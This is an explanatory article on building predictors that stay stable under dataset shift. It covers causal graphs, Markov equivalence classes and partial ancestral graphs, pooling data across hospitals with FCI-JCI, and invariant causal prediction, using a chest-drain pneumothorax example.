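# Building shift-stable predictors from partial causal knowledge and Markov equivalence classes

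## Stable prediction and partial causal graphs: the background

A predictive model estimates an outcome, such as a diagnosis, from a set of measured features. People often train such a model on data from one place and use it in another, where the process that generates the data may differ. This difference is called dataset shift. A predictor is shift-stable if the relation it uses between features and outcome stays the same when specified parts of that process change. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) used the term for the common aim of several methods developed in separate frameworks.

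Older remedies for dataset shift reweight the training data to resemble a sample from the place where the model will be used. A developer whose model may end up in hundreds of hospitals will not have a sample from each. The alternative is to decide in advance which relationships between variables will hold in new settings. Causal knowledge makes this possible, and researchers usually represent it as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Many methods for stable prediction assume a complete graph, but data and expertise together often supply only part of one.

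### A cause and an effect of the same outcome

Pneumothorax is a collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The drain is therefore an effect of the disease, through the doctor's decision to treat it. A recent chest injury is one of the disease's causes. Suppose there are two hospitals, and the second has twice the first's share of injured patients and takes its X-rays on arrival, before most treatment.

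| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with a recent chest injury | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Pneumothorax among the injured | 40% | 40% |
| Pneumothorax among the uninjured | 10% | 10% |
| Pneumothorax overall | 20% | 30% |
| Drain visible, patients with pneumothorax | 80% | 10% |
| Drain visible, patients without it | 2% | 2% |
| Pneumothorax if a drain is visible | 91% | 68% |
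| Pneumothorax if no drain is visible | 5% | 28% |

At the first hospital, the drain is a much better feature than the injury. A model trained there on drains alone would give every patient without a drain a 5% risk, but at the second hospital the true risk for those patients is 28%. A model trained on injuries would predict less accurately at the first hospital, but its risk estimates would be correct at both.

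Real classifiers do learn to rely on the drain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that an image classifier can learn to detect the treatment rather than the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports an earlier test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a classifier's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it) was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Both figures come from a single image collection, so they are evidence that the classifier relies on the drain but only indirect evidence of how well it would perform on images from elsewhere.

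A sepsis model tested at several hospitals is a less clear-cut case. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The first version of the model, which the software company Epic Systems released in 2018, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 depending on the site. They name its use of antibiotics as predictors as one possible reason for its poor record. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the feature is partly an effect of the outcome, like the drain. But they also name the labels used in development, and sepsis was more common at some sites than others (from 2.2% to 7.1% of encounters), so the spread in AUROC does not by itself prove that any particular relation changed between sites.

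### Environments, mechanisms and stable distributions

An environment, also called a context or domain, is one setting in which data arise, such as a hospital or an experimental condition. Source environments supply the training data. The target is the environment where people will use the predictor, which the training data may not cover at all. A mechanism is the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. In the example, the mechanism of the drain consists of the hospital's rules on treatment and X-ray timing. A variable is mutable if its mechanism may differ between environments. Injury and drain are mutable here, but pneumothorax is not, because its risk given an injury is the same at both hospitals.

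Write Y for the outcome, **Z** for a set of features and P⁽ᵉ⁾ for the distribution in environment e. The conditional distribution of Y given **Z** is stable, or invariant, if

P⁽ᵉ⁾(Y | **Z**) = P⁽ᶠ⁾(Y | **Z**) for every two environments e and f under consideration.

This definition comes from *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020). Some work on regression requires only that the average of Y given **Z** stay the same. The set **Z** may be empty, and the resulting predictor, which ignores all features and always returns the base rate, can be stable but nearly useless.

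Whether a predictor counts as stable depends on which shifts are under consideration. Subbaswamy and Saria describe a pneumonia classifier whose training hospitals use different X-ray equipment but follow the same imaging protocols. A method that searches for a relation common to all these hospitals will find one that tolerates new equipment. That relation may still fail at a hospital with a different protocol, and the developers could not tell this from the search. To know which changes a predictor withstands, they need some account of how the data arise, which the graph provides.

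### Causal graphs and d-separation

A causal graph has one node per variable. A directed edge A → B means that A is a direct cause of B, relative to the variables in the graph. A bidirected edge A ↔ B means that A and B have a latent confounder, which is an unmeasured common cause. Two variables can have both kinds of edge between them. A variable's parents are its direct causes, its ancestors are the variables with a directed path to it, and its descendants are the variables it has a directed path to. The graphs here have no directed cycles, and one with only directed edges is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

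How association travels through a graph depends on three small patterns.

- In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are associated, and holding B fixed removes the association. Asthma can send a pneumonia patient to intensive care, and intensive care lowers the risk of death.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the same holds. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, so cancer and aspirin go together until one looks at smokers and non-smokers separately.
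- In a collider, A → B ← C, the two arrowheads meet at B and everything is reversed. Lung cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. If nothing else connects them, cancer and aspirin are independent, but they become associated among patients who report pain, since pain that persists despite aspirin points to a serious cause.

Pearl's rule of d-separation extends these patterns to whole graphs. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) states it in a form that covers bidirected edges. A path is a sequence of edges that visits no node twice, whichever way the edges point. A set **Z** blocks a path if **Z** contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and **Z** contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. **Z** d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. In an acyclic graph, d-separation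 implies conditional independence in the data, which is called the Markov property.

The environment can enter the graph as an extra node, a context variable E that records which environment a case comes from or some aspect of that environment. E has an arrow into each mutable variable and none coming back, because the patients' condition does not affect which hospital is labelled the first. In the example, the graph is X → Y → D with E → X and E → D, where X is injury, Y is pneumothorax and D is the drain.

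Now suppose that **Z** d-separates E from Y. By the Markov property, Y is independent of E given **Z**, so P(Y | **Z**, E = e) equals P(Y | **Z**) for every e. But P(Y | **Z**, E = e) is just the conditional distribution in environment e. All environments therefore share it, and it is stable. Such a **Z** is a separating set. Nothing in the argument requires data from every e, so the conclusion extends to a target nobody has sampled, provided that the target has the same graph and differs only in mechanisms that E points to. (It must also not produce feature values that the sources never contained, for which there is nothing to estimate.)

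The test agrees with the table. Conditioning on X alone blocks the path E → X → Y, and the collider D blocks the path E → D ← Y, so injury (X) is a separating set. Adding D to the set opens the path through the collider and makes the predictor unstable. Dropping both features leaves E → X → Y open, so the base rate moves from 20% to 30%.

A stable predictor can include effects of the outcome. If pneumothorax causes breathlessness in the same way everywhere, E has no arrow into breathlessness, and injury and breathlessness together still separate E from Y. This would fail if the drain relieved the breathlessness, because breathlessness would then be a descendant of D. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) make the same point with skin cancer in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* In their example, the causes of the disease form an invariant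 set, and adding a symptom whose mechanism has not shifted gives a larger invariant set that may allow more accurate predictions.

Using a cause of Y as a predictor does not guarantee stability either. Suppose an unrecorded lung condition makes people prone to both chest injury (X) and pneumothorax (Y). The graph gains an edge X ↔ Y, and X becomes a collider on the path E → X ↔ Y. Conditioning on X opens this path, while leaving X out keeps E → X → Y open, so no set of recorded features separates E from Y.

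Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) work through such a case in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*. A model must diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Prescription policy varies by hospital, and the records omit smoking. The context variable points to aspirin, and the hidden smoking variable links aspirin to cancer. Conditioning on aspirin, or on its descendant pain, opens the path from the context to cancer, so only the empty set is separating. If the hospitals had recorded smoking, all three features together would have been a separating set.

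### When stability does not imply separation

Separation implies stability, but the converse is false. Suppose a one-unit increase in either of two mutable features raises Y by one unit, and that at the second hospital one feature is on average a unit higher than at the first and the other a unit lower. The two changes cancel, so the distribution of Y can be identical at both hospitals even though both paths from E to Y are open. At a third hospital, where only one of the features has shifted, the distribution of Y is different.

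The faithfulness assumption rules this out by requiring that the data show no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. Kostin and colleagues note that the correspondence between d-separation and invariance becomes exact under faithfulness. Some theory supports the assumption. Mooij and colleagues cite a result by Meek that, for DAGs with finite-valued or with linear Gaussian variables, faithfulness fails only for exceptional parameter values. Near-cancellations are less exceptional, though, and they leave weak dependences that are hard to tell from independence with a few hundred patients.

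A developer who already has the graph does not need faithfulness, because separation implies stability under the Markov property alone. Anyone who starts from independences in data needs the assumption to draw conclusions about the graph or about a hospital outside the data.

### Why data leave several graphs standing

With two variables and one environment, the independences do not determine the direction of an arrow. Any joint distribution factorises both as P(X)P(Y | X), which matches X → Y, and as P(Y)P(X | Y), which matches Y → X. But the direction matters for stability. If X is mutable and there is no latent confounder, P(Y | X) is stable under X → Y and unstable under Y → X.

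A third variable only sometimes helps identify causal direction. The chain A → B → C, its reversal A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B, and they imply no other independence. Zhang (2008), in *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs*, uses the chain and the fork to show that setting A from outside changes B under the chain but not under the fork. Observational data cannot distinguish the two without strong assumptions about the form of the mechanisms. The collider A → B ← C is different because it implies that A and C are independent marginally but dependent given B.

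Graphs that imply the same conditional independences among the measured variables are Markov equivalent, and all graphs equivalent to a given one form its Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have edges between the same pairs of variables and the same unshielded colliders, meaning colliders A → B ← C in which A and C are not adjacent. Three variables allow 25 DAGs, which fall into 11 classes. The number of DAGs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, as *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes, so listing the members of a class soon becomes impractical.

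When there are no latent confounders, a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) represents a whole Markov equivalence class. It has the adjacencies that all members share. An edge is directed in the CPDAG if it has the same direction in every member, and otherwise it is undirected. The collider A → B ← C therefore keeps both arrows, while the chain A → B → C becomes A – B – C, which represents the three DAGs with these adjacencies that are not colliders. In the hospital example, data from the first hospital alone on injury (X), pneumothorax (Y) and drain (D) would yield X – Y – D if injury affects the chance of a drain only through the disease. The data would then not show which of the two features is the cause of the disease and which is the effect. Any doctor could tell in this case, but perhaps nobody could with forty laboratory values.

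### Hidden common causes and the partial ancestral graph

Latent confounders make the class larger. Richardson and Spirtes's *Ancestral Graph Markov Models* introduced the maximal ancestral graph (MAG), which represents a DAG with hidden variables using only the measured ones. A MAG has at most one edge between any two variables. Leaving aside selection effects, where a variable's value influences who enters the data, two conditions define it. It is ancestral, meaning that it has no directed cycles and no bidirected edge joins a variable to its own ancestor. It is also maximal, meaning that for any two variables without an edge between them, some set of the others separates them, so every missing edge corresponds to an independence.

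Edges in a MAG are less specific than edges in a causal graph. A → B means A is a cause of B, perhaps through other variables. A ↔ B means neither causes the other, so they share a latent cause. When smoking is unrecorded, the MAG for the aspirin example has the edges cancer ↔ aspirin, cancer → pain and aspirin → pain. A MAG allows only one edge per pair of variables, so a graph with both A → B and A ↔ B becomes the MAG A → B, which no longer shows the confounder.

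Different MAGs can also be Markov equivalent. Like equivalent DAGs, they must share adjacencies and unshielded colliders. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Zhang, 2012) sets out the further condition that certain shielded colliders must match too. A partial ancestral graph (PAG) represents such a class. Each edge end has an arrowhead if it is an arrowhead in every MAG in the class, a tail if it is a tail in every one, and a circle if it varies between them.

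| Edge in a PAG | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A is a cause of B in every graph of the class; a latent confounder may exist as well |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other in any graph of the class; they share a latent cause |
| A ∘→ B | B is not a cause of A in any graph; A is a cause of B in some and not in others |
| A ∘–∘ B | Each end is an arrowhead in some graphs and a tail in others |

If the only variables are X and Y and they are dependent, the PAG is X ∘–∘ Y, which can mean X → Y, X ← Y or X ↔ Y. The three-variable collider gives A ∘→ B ←∘ C. Unlike the CPDAG, this PAG does not establish that A causes B, because a hidden common cause would leave the same independences. In the aspirin case, each of the three recorded variables is adjacent to the other two and no independence holds, so all six edge ends in the PAG are circles.

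A directed edge in a PAG may be confounded by a latent variable, unless the edge is visible, which means it is guaranteed to be free of latent confounding. Maathuis and Colombo (2015) give Zhang's condition for visibility in *A Generalized Back-Door Criterion*. The edge A → B is visible if some variable C, not adjacent to B, has an edge with an arrowhead at A. It is also visible if a path from such a C has an arrowhead at A and every variable between C and A is a collider on the path and a parent of B.

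The smallest example has four variables and is called a Y structure: W₁ ∘→ A ←∘ W₂, with A → B. Suppose the data show that W₁ and W₂ are independent but become dependent given A, and that each depends on B but is independent of B given A. The first pattern makes A a collider between W₁ and W₂, which puts an arrowhead at A on both edges. The second means that A is not a collider between W₁ and B, so the edge from A to B must have a tail at A. If a latent variable also caused both A and B, A would be a collider on the path from W₁ through A and that variable to B, so conditioning on A would make W₁ and B dependent, contrary to the data. Hence, in every graph of the class, A causes B and no confounder links them. *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (2012) also sets out this result. If B is the outcome and A is the only mutable variable, P(B | A) is stable, and we can conclude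 this without knowing whether W₁ and W₂ cause A.

### What the whole graph would give

With the full graph and a list of the mutable variables, a developer could test every feature set by d-separation and keep the most accurate one that passes. Kostin and colleagues state that, if there are no latent confounders and the outcome itself is not mutable, this set contains all features except the mutable direct effects of the outcome and the descendants of those effects. Where only the empty set passes, as in the aspirin case, the developer could also use the graph to determine whether an interventional distribution is identifiable. An interventional distribution is the one that would hold if someone set a variable, here aspirin use, from outside. It is identifiable if the same calculation on the recorded data gives it for every model that fits the graph.

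Developers who have only a PAG, a CPDAG or some independence tests on data from several hospitals need to know how much of the graph a stable predictor requires and what they can guarantee while some edge directions remain unknown. A cautious standard is to accept only certified predictors, meaning those proved stable in every graph of the class under the stated assumptions. For some classes, no feature set meets this standard. One example is X ∘–∘ Y with X mutable, where P(Y | X) is unstable if Y causes X, and the base rate P(Y) is unstable if X causes Y.

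## Pooling data from several contexts and learning the partial graph

Data from the first hospital alone leave X – Y – D undirected, where X is injury, Y is pneumothorax and D is the drain. Pooled data from both hospitals also show which hospital each patient attended. Joint Causal Inference, the framework that Mooij and colleagues developed, treats the hospital as a variable like any other. The procedure has four steps.

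1. Add one or more context variables to each dataset, such as a column for the hospital.
2. Pool the datasets into one table.
3. Check whether the context variables are related to each other in ways that violate faithfulness. If they are, merge some of them or leave out some contexts.
4. Run an ordinary causal discovery algorithm on the table, and supply what is already clear about the context variables' place in the graph.

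A randomised trial is the simplest case. If the treatment and control groups are separate datasets, each with the same single measured outcome, neither contains any dependence to test. When they are pooled into one table with a column for treatment, a difference between the groups becomes a dependence between treatment and outcome. Since a coin flip assigned the treatment, this dependence means that treatment affects the outcome. Mooij and colleagues point out that methods which test each dataset separately and then combine the results cannot detect this effect.

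Pooling the data without the hospital column can create an association that exists in neither hospital. Suppose the two hospitals contribute the same number of patients. Among all patients with pneumothorax, the drain is then visible in 33% of those with an injury and 57% of those without. Yet within each hospital, injury makes no difference to whether the drain is visible once we know whether the patient has pneumothorax. The gap arises because most injured patients with pneumothorax come from the second hospital, which takes its X-rays before treatment. If the table includes the hospital column, an analyst can hold the hospital fixed, and the association disappears.

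A context variable can also record a drug, a laboratory, the time of day or a patient population. The framework covers both experiments that set a variable to a chosen value and changes that only alter a mechanism, and the analyst need not know which occurred. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2018) applies it to target domains whose outcomes are missing.

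### Assumptions about the context

The framework always assumes that a single causal model generates both the context variables and the measured ones, that the pooled distribution is faithful to the model's graph, and that there are no selection effects. The single model can have a cycle even if no individual context does. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a car, where the engine drives the wheels when the car goes uphill and the wheels drive the engine when it goes downhill. A joint graph of both situations needs arrows in both directions, which rules out algorithms that assume an acyclic graph.

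Three further assumptions concern the place of the context variables, and all three are optional.

**Exogeneity** means that no measured variable causes a context variable. This is easy to defend when the context is a patient's age or an intervention that preceded all measurements. It fails if the context variable is a treatment that a doctor chose after an examination whose results are among the features. It would also fail in the hospital example if ambulances took badly injured patients to the second hospital, because injury would then affect the hospital label.

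**Randomization** means that no latent confounder links a context variable to a measured one. This holds in an experiment that shuffles the samples, divides them into batches, treats each batch according to a fixed plan and then measures the results, provided that the context variables describe the treatment completely. Mooij and colleagues show that it can fail even when a coin flip assigns the treatment. Suppose the coin decides which plants get sugar dissolved in water and which get nothing. If the dataset includes only the sugar, an analyst who assumes exogeneity and randomization will conclude that sugar makes plants grow, although the water may be responsible. The unrecorded coin flip is a common cause of sugar and water. Without the randomization assumption, the analyst could not tell from the same data whether sugar affects growth or only shares a cause with it.

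Hospital labels will often violate randomization, since the neighbourhood a patient lives in can influence both the choice of hospital and the risk of injury. This matters less for stable prediction than for causal claims. With a single context variable E and under exogeneity, whether a feature set blocks the paths from E to Y depends on the edge marks at the measured variables. E → X and E ↔ X both have an arrowhead at X, so the same feature sets separate E from Y in either case.

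**Genericity** states that every pair of context variables has a latent common cause and that no context variable causes another, so it excludes independent context variables. Mooij and colleagues prove that, if exogeneity and randomization hold, assuming genericity does not distort conclusions about the measured variables as long as there are no conditional independences among the context variables. A common design that meets this last condition has one baseline and several experiments that each apply a single intervention. A trial of two drugs with four equal groups (neither drug, only the first, only the second, or both) does not meet it, because whether a patient received one drug is independent of whether they received the other. An analyst can check the design for such independences and, in this trial, assume instead that there is no edge between the two context variables.

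Genericity mainly saves computing time, so dropping it does little harm. It makes no sense without the other two assumptions. For example, if a laboratory's identity and its temperature are both context variables, and latent confounders link both to the measurements, the data will look different depending on whether the laboratory determines the temperature or both depend on location.

### From independence tests to a PAG

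The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) builds a PAG from the results of independence tests and allows for latent confounders. FCI-JCI, Mooij and colleagues' variant for pooled data, adds their assumptions about the context. In the hospital example, the true graph is E → X → Y → D plus the arrow E → D, where E is the context variable. The steps below assume that every test result is correct.

**Skeleton.** FCI starts with an edge between every two variables, six in all, with a circle at each end. It deletes an edge if it finds a set of variables that makes the two independent when held fixed, and it records that set. All six pairs are dependent when nothing is held fixed. E and Y are independent given X, so FCI deletes E – Y and records {X}. Holding Y fixed does not make X and D independent, as the 33% and 57% above show, but holding both Y and E fixed does, so FCI deletes X – D and records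 {Y, E}. The four remaining edges form a ring, E – X – Y – D – E.

**Colliders.** FCI next checks each variable that is adjacent to both members of a non-adjacent pair. The variable is a collider between them if the pair's recorded set leaves it out. X and D are both adjacent to E and Y, whose recorded set is {X}, so D is a collider and X is not. E and Y are both adjacent to X and D, whose recorded set is {E, Y}, so neither is a collider. FCI therefore orients the edges at D as Y ∘→ D and E ∘→ D.

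The remaining rules exclude edge marks that would create a new collider or violate the definition of an ancestral graph. Suppose the edge between Y and D also had an arrowhead at Y, making it Y ↔ D. Since Y is not a collider, its other edge would have to be Y → X. In the same way, X → E and E → D would follow. Y would then be an ancestor of D, which rules out Y ↔ D in an ancestral graph, so the edge must be Y → D. The same argument in the other direction around the ring gives E → D.

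Even without any assumption about E, the pooled table shows that the drain is an effect of the disease. It does not show whether injury is a cause, because the data would also fit Y → X → E → D, where injury affects which hospital the patient attends. Assuming that E is exogenous rules out this graph, since the edge from E must then have an arrowhead at X. Because X is not a collider, its edge to Y must have a tail at X, so X → Y.

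| Data and assumptions | Edges in the PAG | Circles left |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital only | X ∘–∘ Y, Y ∘–∘ D | 4 |
| Both hospitals, no label | X ∘–∘ Y, Y ∘–∘ D, X ∘–∘ D | 6 |
| Both hospitals, with label | E ∘–∘ X, X ∘–∘ Y, Y → D, E → D | 4 |
| The same, with exogeneity | E ∘→ X, X → Y, Y → D, E → D | 1 |
| The same, with randomization too | E → X, X → Y, Y → D, E → D | 0 |

The edges X → Y and Y → D are also visible. The Y structure needed four variables to yield a visible edge, but under exogeneity the context variable supplies the necessary arrowhead, so three are enough when E and X are dependent, X and Y are dependent, and E is independent of Y given X. Mooij and colleagues credit this pattern to LCD, an algorithm that Cooper published in 1997. Geneticists have used a closely related algorithm with DNA variants as the context variables, since gene activity cannot alter a person's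 DNA.

A context variable does not always help this much. Suppose both hospitals had the same share of injured patients, so that only the drain were mutable. E would be independent of X and Y, and FCI would return X ∘–∘ Y ∘→ D ←∘ E. Knowing that E is exogenous would add nothing, because the arrowhead at D would already be there. To orient the edge between X and Y, the developer would need medical knowledge or a context that changes the injury mechanism.

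Mooij and colleagues prove that, given correct test results, an acyclic graph and faithfulness, FCI-JCI is sound under whichever of the assumptions hold, meaning that the true MAG is always among those the PAG represents. Under the same conditions, they prove completeness only for the versions with none or all three of the assumptions about the context. Completeness means that the independences and assumptions could not resolve any of the remaining circles. A developer who assumes exogeneity alone can trust every arrowhead and tail, but some of the circles may be unnecessary. Unnecessary circles can prevent the developer from certifying a predictor, but they cannot lead to a false certificate.

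### Choices in setting up the analysis

**One label or several context variables.** A single column for the hospital is simple, but it can hide the direction of an effect. For example, a laboratory value A may affect another value, B, while the mechanism of A is different at a second hospital and the mechanism of B is different at a third. A single label is then adjacent to both A and B, every pair of these three variables is dependent whatever is held fixed, and the edge between A and B stays undirected. The developer can instead use two columns, one marking patients of the second hospital and one marking patients of the third, without knowing in advance what is different about either hospital. The second hospital's column is independent of B given A and the third hospital's column, which yields A → B by the same reasoning as before.

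Separate columns for equipment and imaging protocol would also let a developer check which of these changes a predictor withstands, but only if the two vary separately in the data. If the hospitals with new equipment are the same ones that use the new protocol, the columns are identical, which violates faithfulness, and the analyst has to merge them.

Adding context variables also increases the number of conditional independence tests. In simulations with ten context variables, FCI-JCI conditioned on a large fraction of their 1,024 subsets. Mooij and colleagues prove that, under exogeneity and randomization, FCI can condition on all the context variables not being tested in every test. This reduces the worst-case number of tests by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of context variables.

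**The independence test.** A table with a hospital column and continuous laboratory values needs a test that can handle both. When a context variable is among the variables held fixed, Mooij and colleagues compute a partial correlation (the correlation that remains after a linear adjustment for the other variables) separately in each context. They then combine the resulting p-values with Fisher's method. For N contexts, the statistic is

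F = −2 (log p₁ + … + log p_N),

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom if the variables are independent in every context. When no context variable is held fixed, they use an ordinary partial correlation on the whole table.

A partial correlation with the hospital column detects a shift in a variable's average, but not a change in its spread alone. Invariant causal prediction, a method by Peters and colleagues, uses a test that detects both. It fits one linear regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the errors in each context with those in the others. Both tests assume linear relations and Gaussian noise within a context. Binary diagnoses violate these assumptions, so a hospital would need a different test, which the framework allows.

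Mooij and colleagues declare a dependence when the p-value is below a significance level of 0.01. For FCI to find the right PAG as the data grow, this threshold has to shrink towards zero. With a fixed number of patients, a stricter threshold removes more spurious edges but raises the risk of missing a real dependence between context and outcome, and so accepting an unstable predictor.

**Known or unknown targets.** The targets of a context variable are the variables whose mechanisms it changes, which makes them the mutable variables. An analyst can learn them from the pooled data by finding which variables E points to, but knowing them in advance still helps. Mooij and colleagues describe an experiment that randomizes a variable but happens to leave its distribution unchanged. The context variable is then independent of its target, so their framework can no longer recover the graph, while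 methods that start from the known target still can.

### Other methods for changing mechanisms

FCI-JCI is one of several methods for soft interventions with unknown targets. A soft intervention changes a variable's mechanism without fixing its value, as most differences between hospitals do. Mooij and colleagues compare their approach with earlier ones, including Eaton and Murphy's Bayesian method, which scores possible graphs, and a method by Rothenhäusler and colleagues for interventions that shift a variable's average by a random amount.

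*Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents CD-NOD, a method for mechanisms that change between domains or over time. CD-NOD uses a single context variable, which can be time. It also checks whether mechanisms change independently of each other, which can orient an edge between two mutable variables, such as A and B above, that independence tests with a single label leave unoriented. Mooij and colleagues' comparison includes an earlier version of the method.

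| Method | Latent confounders | Mechanisms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCI-JCI | Allowed | Any form, no cycles | A PAG that includes the context variables |
| Eaton and Murphy | Excluded | Any form, no cycles | High-scoring DAGs and the targets |
| Rothenhäusler and colleagues | Allowed | Linear, cycles allowed under a condition | A linear causal graph and the targets |
| CD-NOD | Excluded | Any form, no cycles | A causal graph and the mutable variables |

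For hospital records, the column on latent confounders matters most. Suppose A and B do not affect each other but have a latent common cause, and one context variable changes A while another changes B. The independences imply that both A and B are colliders, so the edge between them needs an arrowhead at each end. FCI can return A ↔ B. A method that allows only directed edges has to return a wrong graph, however much data it is given. A developer who then uses d-separation on that graph may certify an unstable predictor.

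Invariant causal prediction does not use a graph. For each feature set, it tests whether the outcome is independent of the context given those features, and it returns the features common to all the sets that pass. Peters and colleagues assumed no latent confounders between the outcome and its direct causes. Mooij and colleagues show that, under exogeneity and faithfulness, the returned features are direct or indirect causes of the outcome even if such confounders exist. In the hospital example, only {X} passes, so the method returns injury. If only the drain were mutable, the empty set would also pass and the method would return nothing, although injury would still be a stable feature.

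### Evidence from simulations and protein data

Mooij and colleagues tested their framework on random linear models with Gaussian noise. Each context variable changed one measured variable by adding a constant to it and, in some tests, also cutting it off from its usual causes. One context was the baseline, and each of the others applied one intervention. The acyclic models came in three sizes.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
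|---|---|---|---|
| Measured variables | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Context variables | 2 in most tests | 10 | 10 |
| Cases per context | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Chance of a direct effect between two variables | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Chance of a latent confounder between two variables | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The main task was to decide which measured variables directly or indirectly cause which others. The results are curves that plot precision (the share of reported relations that are real) against recall (the share of real relations that a method reports).

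For the small models, much of the comparison used ASD, a slow algorithm that searches for the graph that best explains the test results, giving more weight to strong dependences. Without context variables, ASD did little better than guessing at finding causal relations, whether it used only the baseline data or all the data. When context variables were included, its most confident answers were almost always right. Most of the improvement came from pooling the data and adding these variables, even with no assumptions about them. Assuming they were exogenous helped only a little, and assuming they were randomized helped only when the task was to find what they affect. Knowing the intervention targets helped considerably. A version of ASD that assumed perfect interventions with known targets did best when that assumption held, but poorly when the interventions only changed mechanisms.

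ASD becomes impractical at around seven variables, so the larger tests used FCI. With ten measured variables, FCI-JCI had almost perfect precision over a considerable range of recall and did better than FCI without context variables. Averaging over 100 resampled versions of the data improved it further. Cooper's three-variable pattern was about as precise and takes far less computing time.

With 100 variables, pooling still helped, but including the context variables no longer did much to help find causes among the measured variables. FCI-JCI without the randomization assumption also drew mostly bidirected edges between context variables and measured ones, although the simulations contained no confounding between them. Mooij and colleagues suspect that near-violations of faithfulness caused this. Replacing E → X with E ↔ X does not by itself change which sets separate E from Y, but it shows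 that some of the independence tests gave wrong results, and the algorithm uses the same tests to determine which edges exist.

These simulations favour the method. The data were linear and Gaussian, as the tests assume, and each context variable had a single target, whereas two real hospitals probably differ in many mechanisms at once. The scores also count correct causal relations, so a graph can score well and still have a wrong edge next to the outcome.

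An application to real data shows how much can remain uncertain. In an earlier version of their paper, Mooij and colleagues analysed measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells, which Sachs and colleagues had collected under different chemical treatments. They used 6,564 cells from eight of the 14 experimental conditions. One treatment was present exactly when two others were absent, so they merged these three context variables into one, leaving six. They ran the algorithm without specifying which molecules the chemicals were supposed to affect.

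With all three assumptions about the context, FCI-JCI oriented most edges, and its result resembled the biologists' consensus network. But some edges pointed the other way, and the different methods disagreed considerably. Biologists also dispute parts of the consensus network, so comparing results with it cannot show which method was right. A reversed edge between the outcome and a mutable feature could be a serious error for prediction, because the developer may mistake an effect like the chest drain for a cause like the injury.

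## Deciding whether a feature set is stable in every graph of the class

A PAG usually has some circles left, and whether they matter for a given feature set depends on where the shift comes from. A developer can ignore the circles if the shift already occurred among the source environments and all of those environments recorded the outcome. If the developer wants protection against a shift that the data do not contain, the direction of a single edge can determine whether a predictor works.

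### Shifts that occurred among the sources

Suppose the pooled table contains the hospital label E, the outcome Y and every feature. Markov equivalent graphs imply the same independences among the measured variables, which here include E. So if a feature set **Z** separates E from Y in one graph of the class, it separates them in all the others.

Without the exogeneity assumption, the pooled data in the hospital example did not show whether injury (X) causes pneumothorax (Y) or the reverse. In both cases, injury separates the hospital label from pneumothorax, so P(Y | X) is the same at the two hospitals.

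The developer can check whether a feature set is stable without the graph, by testing whether the outcome is independent of the source label given those features. The result holds for the sources but may not hold for a target, which could differ from them in some other mechanism.

### Testing feature sets one at a time

Invariant causal prediction runs such a test on every feature set and returns only the features that all the accepted sets share. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that for some feature set S, one linear relation holds in every environment e:

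Y⁽ᵉ⁾ = μ + Σ γₖXₖ⁽ᵉ⁾ + ε⁽ᵉ⁾, where the sum runs over the features k in S.

Suppose Y is a linear function of the features in a set S plus noise ε, where ε is independent of those features, and the coefficients and the distribution of ε are the same in every environment. In a linear model without latent confounders, the direct causes of Y form such a set, provided that the mechanism of Y does not change. The analyst tests each feature set for this relation at a significance level α.

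With probability at least 1 − α, every returned feature belongs to S. The returned features are common to all accepted subsets, so a feature outside S can be returned only if the test rejects S, which happens with probability at most α. The analyst therefore does not need to correct for the number of subsets tested, even though 20 features have more than a million subsets.

One example comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the experimental data than in the observational data, so the empty set failed the test. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only that gene passed.

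The returned features are meant to be causes, but they do not always make a stable predictor. Suppose injury leads to pneumothorax only by breaking a rib, and the hospitals differ in their share of injured patients. The graph is E → X → F → Y, where F is the fracture. Injury alone passes the test, and so does fracture alone. The two sets have no feature in common, so the method returns no features. A predictor with no features would be unstable because the base rate of pneumothorax depends on the share of injured patients.

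In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) changed the last step to suit prediction. They choose the accepted subset with the smallest validation error instead of intersecting all the accepted subsets. The chosen subset may include features that do not cause the outcome, such as a symptom whose mechanism is the same everywhere.

The change also makes it dangerous to accept an unstable set, which the test will do when there are too few patients to expose a shift. In the original method this does little harm, since an extra accepted set can only shorten the list of returned features. But a developer who picks the most accurate accepted set may well choose an unstable one, because features like the chest drain often predict very accurately in the sources. The level α doesn't limit this mistake, because it only controls how often the test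 rejects a stable set.

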